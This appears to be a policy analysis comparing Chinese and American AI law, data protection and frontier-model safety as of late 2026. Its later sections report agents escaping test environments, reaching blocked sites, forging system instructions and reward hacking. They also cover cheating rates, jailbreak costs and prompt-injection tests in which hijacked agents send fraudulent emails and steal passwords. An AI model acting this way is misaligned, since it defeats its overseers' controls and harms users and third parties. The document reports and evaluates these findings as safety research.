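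The US government has abolished its only general control on exporting models. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation from January 2025, would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as China now proposes. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new regulation formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. The new regulation covers chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely, but not model weights.

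The two governments' export measures work in nearly opposite ways. The Chinese draft would regulate the transfer of a model's weights but leave foreigners free to use the model online. The American directive cut off online use by foreigners, even those who had never left the United States.

### Enforcement

China enforces its content rules before and after release. A company that fails the filing cannot launch its service. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. These are the regulator's own figures, and they do not separate political cases from those involving fraud or danger to the public.

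The penalties in US state laws are small for the companies they cover. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI and Anthropic together earn in about five minutes. The requirement to publish a framework may influence companies more than the fine, because customers, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with what it published. Federal export controls are much more forceful, but officials have used them case by case.

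Incident reporting is weak in many countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by Chinese researchers, examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

For AI-specific rules alone, leaving privacy and surveillance law aside, the legal half of the grid looks like this in December 2026:

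| Protection | China: written law | China: enforcement | US: written law | US: enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users from companies | National rules on labels, discrimination and fair dealing | Review before release; campaigns afterwards | No general federal AI law; some state rules, such as California's on companion chatbots | Varies by state |
| Citizens from the state | Little; real-name checks make users easier to trace | No independent check in the AI rules | Little in the AI safety laws; other law matters more | Courts, mostly under other law |
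| The public from misuse or accidents | Bans on dangerous content; no required test for weapons or loss of control | Strong for content, weak for catastrophic risks | Frontier developers' own frameworks, binding in California and from January 2027 in New York | Small state fines; federal export orders case by case |
| The state from speech it dislikes (recorded separately) | Models must uphold "core socialist values" | Officials question models before release | No general rule; a 2025 order requires "ideological neutrality" in models that federal agencies buy | Through government contracts only |

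Premise 2 is therefore too simple as a claim about AI law. China has weaker written rules than the United States on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, the dangers that worry many American safety researchers most, but stronger national rules on labeling and on what a chatbot may tell its users. Chinese developers also have to do censorship work that American developers do not, and they must wait for officials to clear even an ordinary chatbot before launch, which American developers normally do not have to do.

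## Personal data: protection from companies and from the state

China has had a national privacy law since November 2021, and the United States still has none. But Chinese people have far less protection than Americans when their own government wants their data. The common claim that China has weaker data guardrails is therefore true of government access to data, but not of its use by companies.

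### China's rules for companies

China's Personal Information Protection Law works much like European privacy law. A company needs a legal ground for anything it does with personal data. This is usually the person's consent, but it can also be, for example, carrying out a contract or dealing with a health emergency, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). People can withdraw their consent, and a company may not deny them service for refusing consent unless the service needs the data. Companies must collect only the data their purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary.

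Stricter rules cover sensitive data, which includes face scans, health records, religious beliefs, bank details, location tracking and anything about a child under 14. A company needs a specific purpose and separate consent to use this data, so a single "I agree" to a long list of terms is not enough.

Under one exception, AI developers may use personal information that is already lawfully public, within a "reasonable scope", unless the person clearly refuses. If the use would seriously affect someone, developers need that person's consent. The law therefore leaves some room for training on web pages that name people, though it does not define how much.

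To send personal data out of China, a company normally needs separate consent and must also pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain a certificate, or sign a standard contract with the recipient. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies with data on very large numbers of people, must store the data in China. The CAC relaxed the transfer rules in March 2024 by exempting most companies that send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad each year.

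China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, covers all kinds of data and ranks them by their importance to the state. China's proposed controls on model exports take their categories of "important" and "core" data from this law. Both this law and the Personal Information Protection Law forbid companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval, which protects the state's control over data at least as much as anyone's privacy.

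For serious violations of the privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its previous year's revenue. The largest known fine came in July 2022, when the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.03 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. It found that Didi had illegally collected about 107 million records of passengers' faces and almost 12 million screenshots from their phones. Even if the violations were real, the timing may have been political, since the CAC had opened its investigation two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The CAC also cited national security risks that it never described. The police handled a more routine case in September 2025, when they penalized Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' data to France without taking any of the required steps.

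### The American patchwork

Congress tried and failed to pass a general privacy law in 2022 and again in 2024, and has not passed one since. A privacy lawyer told Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, that some of these efforts failed because lawmakers from California and other states did not want a federal law to override their own. Another specialist called the chance of a law passing in 2026 "vanishingly small".

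Separate U.S. federal laws cover health, finance, education and children's data. Whether they apply depends more on the type of organization holding the data than on the type of information. The health privacy law, for example, binds hospitals and insurers, so it usually does not cover a medical question someone types into a chatbot.

States have filled part of the gap. Four passed general consumer privacy laws in 2026, bringing the total to 24 of the 50 states, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online*. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's new laws take effect in January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). State privacy laws apply to out-of-state companies that collect data about residents, but most exempt small businesses and all exempt data that federal laws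 already cover, according to Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. In 2019 it made Facebook pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. Deletion is a severe penalty for an AI developer because it takes away what the company gained from the data. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind, and a company does not deceive users about extensive data collection if its privacy policy openly discloses it.

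U.S. state officials can also enforce privacy law forcefully. In 2024, Meta settled a Texas lawsuit over face recognition for $1.4 billion, more than China fined Didi. American privacy law has gaps, but breaking it can cost a company at least as much as breaking China's.

The SECURE Data Act, a bill now in the House, would set one national privacy standard. Companies would need consent for sensitive data, but they could target advertising and sell other data unless people opted out. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) explains that the bill would override state laws on the same subjects and would not let individuals sue. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee handling the bill, defended it by saying "We're competing with China to innovate", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), although Roll Call gives the last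 word as "regulate". If he meant that strict privacy rules would put American companies at a disadvantage, China is a poor example, because its companies already face a national privacy law.

### What Chinese officials can obtain

China's privacy law also applies to government bodies. They may handle only the data they need for their legal duties, and they must notify the people whose data they handle. But they can skip the notice if secrecy rules apply or if it would impede their work, and these exceptions will cover almost any police or intelligence investigation.

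Other laws require companies to help the authorities. Article 35 of the Data Security Law lets the police and security agencies obtain data for national security or criminal investigations after "strict approval formalities", and the organizations concerned must cooperate, according to the translation in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). The article does not require court approval. The Counterterrorism Law requires internet companies to help the authorities decrypt data. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 goes further and requires all organizations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work and to keep what they learn of it secret.

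Lawyers disagree about what Article 7 requires. Many American officials believe that it obliges any Chinese company to hand over whatever an agency requests. Lawyers for Huawei argued that it does not require a company to plant backdoors in its products, and the law does require agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights. In practice, the wording matters less than who can enforce those limits. Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, places cybersecurity work under the Communist Party's leadership. China's courts also answer to the Party, so a company that considered a demand unlawful could not challenge it before an independent judge.

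Agencies publish no count of their demands, so the public knows little about how often they use these powers. The clearest case of a company handing over a user's data dates from 2004, when Yahoo's Chinese business gave the authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao, who had sent a summary of censorship instructions abroad by email. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for behavior as ordinary as using too much electricity. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the chatbot company DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance system, but released no evidence. The laws make such sharing possible, and the secrecy duty would keep the public from learning about it.

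### What American officials can search, collect and buy

American police generally need a judge's warrant to read someone's private messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that they also need one to get a phone company's records of a phone's location over an extended period. Warrants can also cover chatbot data. In 2025 it emerged that federal investigators in a child-abuse case had used one to demand a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI.

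US agencies work under looser rules when they gather foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and American internet companies must help. A special court approves the procedures each year but not the individual targets. A Chinese or Italian user of an American service therefore has much less protection from the US government than an American.

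The agencies also pick up messages between their targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) describes improper FBI searches for information about Americans, including some related to the 2020 racial justice protests and the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Officials say that they have since reduced such searches and that requiring a warrant would be too cumbersome. A federal judge in New York disagreed about requiring a warrant in a ruling made public in January 2025. Later that year the FBI closed an office that watched for abuses of the program, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026).

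Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection continues under existing court orders that allow it until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November, the director of national intelligence testified that the volume of foreign communications had not fallen substantially (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The House voted in April to renew the law with more checks, such as monthly reviews of FBI searches about Americans, but the Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up that bill.

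American agencies can often avoid needing a warrant by buying personal data from brokers, who collect information such as people's movements from phone apps. In Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared this to a police officer paying a landlord to be let into a tenant's apartment. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, 80 civil rights groups asked Democratic leaders to try again in the new Congress.

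Government purchases of personal data are probably the largest gap in Americans' protection from their government. Agencies can buy so much because weak rules let companies collect and sell so much. Still, Americans can find out about these practices and fight them. In the November elections, voters in several cities chose to remove Flock cameras, which monitor roads, or to require public approval for new ones. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to vote on police cameras.

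### What DeepSeek and OpenAI do with conversations

DeepSeek and OpenAI, which make the two best-known chatbots in this dispute, treated ordinary users' conversations similarly under their 2025 privacy policies. Both kept conversations and could train models on them unless the user opted out. Both could also give data to the authorities if they believed the law required it.

The main difference was that DeepSeek stored the data in China, within reach of the agencies and laws described above. OpenAI also published counts of the government requests it received. But its users' data was not always safe from American courts. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new ones ended that September.

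Whether a Chinese or an American service is riskier depends on the user. Chinese police have little power over someone in Ohio who asks DeepSeek about a tax problem, while American police could arrest that person. DeepSeek is much riskier for a Chinese dissident in Ohio whose parents live in Shanghai, or for an engineer who pastes in an employer's trade secrets. These risks apply to DeepSeek's own app and online service, not to copies of its models that other companies run.

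### The Italian and South Korean cases

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority called the response completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek was later more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

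DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 while the country's privacy regulator investigated. In April the regulator reported that DeepSeek had transferred data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' requests to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the requests, and the regulator told it to have Volcano Engine's copies deleted. Downloads resumed at the end of April.

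Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for training on personal data without a proper legal basis, failing to check users' ages and not reporting a data breach. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 after OpenAI appealed. South Korea also fined OpenAI over the breach, but only 3.6 million won (less than $3,000).

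Both companies launched first and dealt with foreign privacy law afterwards, so these cases do not show that only Chinese chatbot companies are careless. DeepSeek was worse in its first months, when it denied that European law applied to it and sent users' requests to another company without asking them.

### Keeping data away from the other country

Both governments also try to stop their people's data from reaching the other. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule applies when a transfer involves data on more than a set number of Americans within 12 months:

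| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Face scans, fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |

Above these thresholds, American companies may not sell the data to Chinese buyers. They may hire Chinese suppliers or staff who would have access to it only if they meet federal security requirements. The rule applies even to data without names. It covers bulk business transfers, so it does not stop individual Americans from typing their medical histories into DeepSeek's app. It also does not restrict sales to American buyers, so a broker can still sell a file of phone locations to the FBI.

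In July 2026, China issued its clearest warning about an American AI product, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic bars users in China, but many Chinese engineers reach the tool through servers abroad. A Reddit user alleged that Anthropic had secretly added code to identify them. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, an Anthropic engineer confirmed that the company had started an "experiment" in March to catch unauthorized resellers and prevent distillation, and promised to remove the code.

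A Chinese government cybersecurity platform then warned that versions of Claude Code released between April and June could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without consent, according to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Alibaba had already told its staff to stop using the tool. The warning covered only certain versions of Claude Code and let users update to a clean version instead, though MacCarthy describes the Chinese authorities as telling people to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that nobody in China had ever had permission to use Claude Code, according to Chow's (2026) *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

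Anthropic had a plausible reason to want to catch distillers, but Americans fear this kind of secret tracking from Chinese software. The Chinese warning served Beijing's interests in its contest with the United States and also gave users accurate information about a tool on their computers.

### Which country's data guardrails are weaker?

China has the stronger written law protecting personal data from companies, at least compared with the 26 American states that have no general privacy law. Enforcement is harder to compare. American cases have produced larger payments, and Americans can often sue companies directly, but Chinese regulators can enforce one law nationwide. China's protections from the state are clearly weaker than America's, both in law and in practice. American protections have serious gaps, especially for foreigners and for data that agencies can buy, but judges sometimes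 rule against the government, and journalists and legislators can expose abuses.

| Protection | China | United States | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users from companies: written law | National law on consent, sensitive data and transfers abroad | Laws for some sectors; general laws in 24 states, four of them not yet in force | United States |
| Users from companies: enforcement | Fines of up to 5% of revenue; some cases also serve political aims | FTC orders, state lawsuits and private suits; large payments but uneven coverage | Unclear |
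| Users from companies: chatbot companies' practice | DeepSeek trains on conversations unless users opt out; early transfers without consent | OpenAI trains on conversations unless users opt out; Anthropic secretly tracked some users | Little difference |
| Citizens from the state: written law | Broad duties to assist and keep quiet; no general need for a court's approval | Warrants for most private messages; exceptions for foreign intelligence and purchased data | China |
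| Citizens from the state: enforcement | No independent court or regulator | Courts, Congress and the press, with some recent loss of oversight | China |
| Citizens from the state: chatbot companies' practice | No public record of DeepSeek resisting demands | OpenAI publishes counts of government requests | Probably China |

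## What developers promise about safety, and how their models behave in tests

The largest American developers publish detailed policies on catastrophic risks, and most Chinese developers do not. In US government tests, Chinese models have refused fewer dangerous requests than American ones. But companies differ widely within each country, and part of the gap in the tests comes from the Chinese practice of releasing open weights.

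### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for. It sets danger thresholds and lists what the developer will do if a model crosses one, such as adding filters, guarding the weights more closely or delaying the release. The developer commits to these rules before it sees the test results, when it has less reason to bend them.

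Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and xAI all have such frameworks. California now requires the largest developers to publish one, so the American lead in this area is no longer purely voluntary. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, finds weaknesses in all of them. Many thresholds are verbal descriptions that a company can interpret in its own favor. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to its release decisions, so its framework does little to restrain the company.

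### Chinese pledges and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and the search company Baidu, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", which may mean catastrophic misuse, and five more companies signed.

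The pledges that Zhang and colleagues quote include no thresholds or conditions under which a company must hold a model back, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken its pledge. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves to other computers, but it has not published the results.

The closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks comes from the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with the social enterprise Concordia AI and released it in July 2025. Under this framework, when a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or public release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and the framework names the benchmarks that developers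 should use to check for this.

The laboratory also runs its own tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers deception, self-replication and how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It also looks at agents in live online communities, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the Shanghai framework is only an example for companies to follow, and it does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

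People from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report represents only its writing group's views, so it doesn't commit these companies to anything.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

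For the institute's summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. These are the overall grades, with scores on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the grades in three of the categories:

| Company | Country | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
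|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

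The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between the two countries' averages. Z.ai and Alibaba also did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute says their grades largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, and it calls leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". Because Chinese companies must satisfy a regulator before launch, they could reasonably argue that they have less need for their own policies on harmful content. That argument does not cover weapons or loss of control, because the regulator does not require tests for them.

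The index probably makes the Chinese companies look somewhat worse than they are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will therefore score badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey. The indicators give credit for taking part in G7 and European Union schemes but not for the Chinese industry's commitments. The index leaves out Moonshot, and its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before the release of Kimi K3.

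### What companies publish about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used AI agents had made public by the end of 2025. One of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a documented safety framework, compared with 15 of the 30 overall. Two native Chinese speakers checked for documents published only in Mandarin.

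Five agents are a very small sample. Even if nationality made no difference, five agents picked at random from these 30 would include one or none with a framework about one time in six. Staufer and colleagues also caution that Chinese companies may follow standards without documenting it publicly.

The one Chinese exception was Z.ai, where the Future of Life Institute found no framework. The two groups' findings probably differ because the agent index accepted broad documents such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, while the institute looked for a full policy on identifying and controlling extreme risks.

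Secrecy about safety is common in both countries. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. For each agent, they looked for eight kinds of safety information. They found all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code, but only one each for the agents from Moonshot and Manus. (Manus has Chinese roots but is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so it is not one of the five.)

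### What companies disclose when their agents misbehave

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI identified a main cause as reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score on a task without doing the task as intended. Agents can learn to do this because developers often train them by rewarding high scores. In this case, the agents were looking for a way to complete their test.

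By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 to see whether a Chinese company would have told the public about such cases.

The papers describe much the same behavior:

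- Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems early in training, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".
- Z.ai, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi reported that agents had used network access to look for answers outside the test.
- DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had blocked other routes, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems.
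- Alibaba ran its Qwen3.8 alongside Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic models. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, showed the strongest tendency to try to leave the test environment, and Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organization's systems, and no outside tester has found such a case. Perhaps no Chinese model has done this, or perhaps a company has kept it quiet. Counting published incidents doesn't show which is true, and it makes the more open company look worse. Some Chinese companies also leave relevant behavior out of their reports. Moonshot wrote about its trouble controlling Kimi K3 but did not mention any tendency to leave the test environment. Yet the model went straight to GitHub when the American startup Frontier Security tested it in an environment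 that accidentally allowed access to certain websites.

Neither country has a general national rule requiring companies to tell the public about such incidents, but the two countries may differ in whether others can disclose them. The public first learned of the OpenAI break-in from Hugging Face, the victim. Colville thinks the public can rely less on such disclosures in China, where serious incidents are reported to the authorities and information about emergencies has become scarcer under Xi. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

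### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Closed models usually have two layers of safeguards: the refusals the model learns in post-training and the filters the company adds around it. CAISI calls these model-level and system-level safeguards.

For the safeguard tests in its July 2026 report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus as the public gets them, with both layers of safeguards on. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models with only the model-level safeguards, as a customer who hosted them and added no filters would. It did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have given different results.

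**Openly malicious requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. The jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so the jailbreak would often have been of little use to an attacker.

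**Building an attack step by step.** CAISI also gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test built on known Chrome weaknesses. It counted how many messages each agent produced, up to 300, before a refusal or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards apparently respond to openly malicious wording but do little when the user doesn't state a harmful purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a detailed wrong answer counted as much as a correct, dangerous one.

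**Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that an AI agent will follow them when it reads the text. CAISI tried 31 public attacks of this kind in a simulated office, using the most effective one against each model for every combination of goal and hiding place. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then searched automatically for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one goal and one hiding place.

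The comparison is fair for a company choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model that it would run on its own servers. It is a poor test of which country's developers train more cautious models, because only the American models had outer filters. To compare the models themselves, CAISI would also have had to run the safeguard tests on the American models with those filters off.

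Refusals can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI break-in, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. GLM-5.2 helps both defenders and attackers when it works on exploits, and CAISI's test cannot show which of them gains more. The biology result is more worrying because the American models show that a developer can block many more of these questions.

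### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 produced a similar result on hacking. NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure ability, so the results don't show whether the public versions of those models would have blocked more of this activity than Kimi K3 did.

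CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 found much larger differences between the two countries' models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, NIST reported. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

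NIST's summary omits how CAISI configured the American models' safeguards, so filters may account for some of the gap. It also gives no separate figures for gpt-oss, which would have been the most useful comparison because it is an open-weight model too.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. This fits China's content rules for chatbots. Users can't infer from this ratio alone how often to expect propaganda, though, since four times a very low rate would still be low.

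The American government presented these results as a victory. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, framing alone would not easily explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks and hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had less than a year earlier, so DeepSeek's 2025 results are a poor description of Chinese models in 2026. But GLM-5.2 came from a different company and was given different tests, so the comparison does not prove that Chinese models in general have improved.

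### Large differences within each country

In December 2026, the American security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 safety tests. One measures how often agents cheat when a task offers a loophole. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Two other closed American models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, cheated 62.8% and 50.9% of the time.

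TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot also cheated at double-digit rates. So did models from the American company Nvidia. Grok and the Gemini model cheated even more often, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, so American models had both the best and the worst results in this test.

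Low cheating rates still matter because working agents encounter such loopholes many times a day. If an agent encounters 20 a day and each choice is independent, it will cheat at least once on more than half of days if its cheating rate is 4.1%, and on about 15% of days if the rate is 0.8%.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, found similarly mixed results in its CheatBench test in October. Grok cheated in 78% of cases, and Gemini and DeepSeek in 75% each, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11%. Claude's rate was more than twice as high as in Gray Swan's test, so the percentages depend heavily on the tasks, but Claude did far better than Grok in both tests.

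American companies also differ greatly in how well they prevent misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests about chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. Attackers can choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak, so the strong safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI protect the public less than they would if every company had them.

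Chinese models differ from one another too. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that, in tests by the testing company Holistic AI, MiniMax M2, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4.5 each answered safely more than 99% of the time, compared with 94% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 81% for a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. MiniMax's model and Claude also resisted every jailbreak, while GPT-4.5 resisted 97% and DeepSeek 87%. These models are now old, and Holistic AI sells its services to businesses, but the results suggest that Chinese developers can build a cautious model.

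The differences can also change over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* followed model families for a year and found that the risk from GPT and Claude models stayed low, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved. A customer therefore needs results for the exact model, not just the company's name or nationality.

### Nationality or open weights?

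Nearly all the leading Chinese models in these tests have open weights, while the leading American models are closed. A simple comparison of the two countries is therefore also a comparison of open and closed models.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals it learned in training but not the developer's filters or account bans, and can remove the refusals too. CAISI warns that this is true however well the model resists jailbreaks, so its results show only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through requests alone. American open-weight models have the same weakness.

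Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions helps to separate the two effects. It records how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, along with these American results:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| American | 2.3% (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
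| Chinese | No result reported | 64.7% (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The American open-weight model did worse than the Chinese one, so openness, or something that usually goes with it, seems to matter more here than nationality. The evidence is thin, because models also differ in size and training, and one model cannot represent a whole group. A result for a closed Chinese model, such as one from Alibaba's Qwen Max line, would help a lot. Nvidia worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the tests, so Gray Swan is unlikely to have designed them to make Nvidia look bad.

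Post-training affects safety in both open and closed models, so open weights do not explain every difference between them. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, and MiniMax's open model did as well as closed American ones. xAI keeps control of Grok, which users reach through its service, but still protects the public badly.

If Chinese companies release powerful models that anyone can alter, then in practice they offer weaker protection from misuse than a careful American service, whatever the cause. This is the strongest support for premise 2 in the evidence on models. But the weakness comes from how the companies choose to distribute their models, and American companies such as Nvidia make the same choice. It does not show that Chinese developers care less about ethics, and stricter rules on how companies collect data would not fix it.

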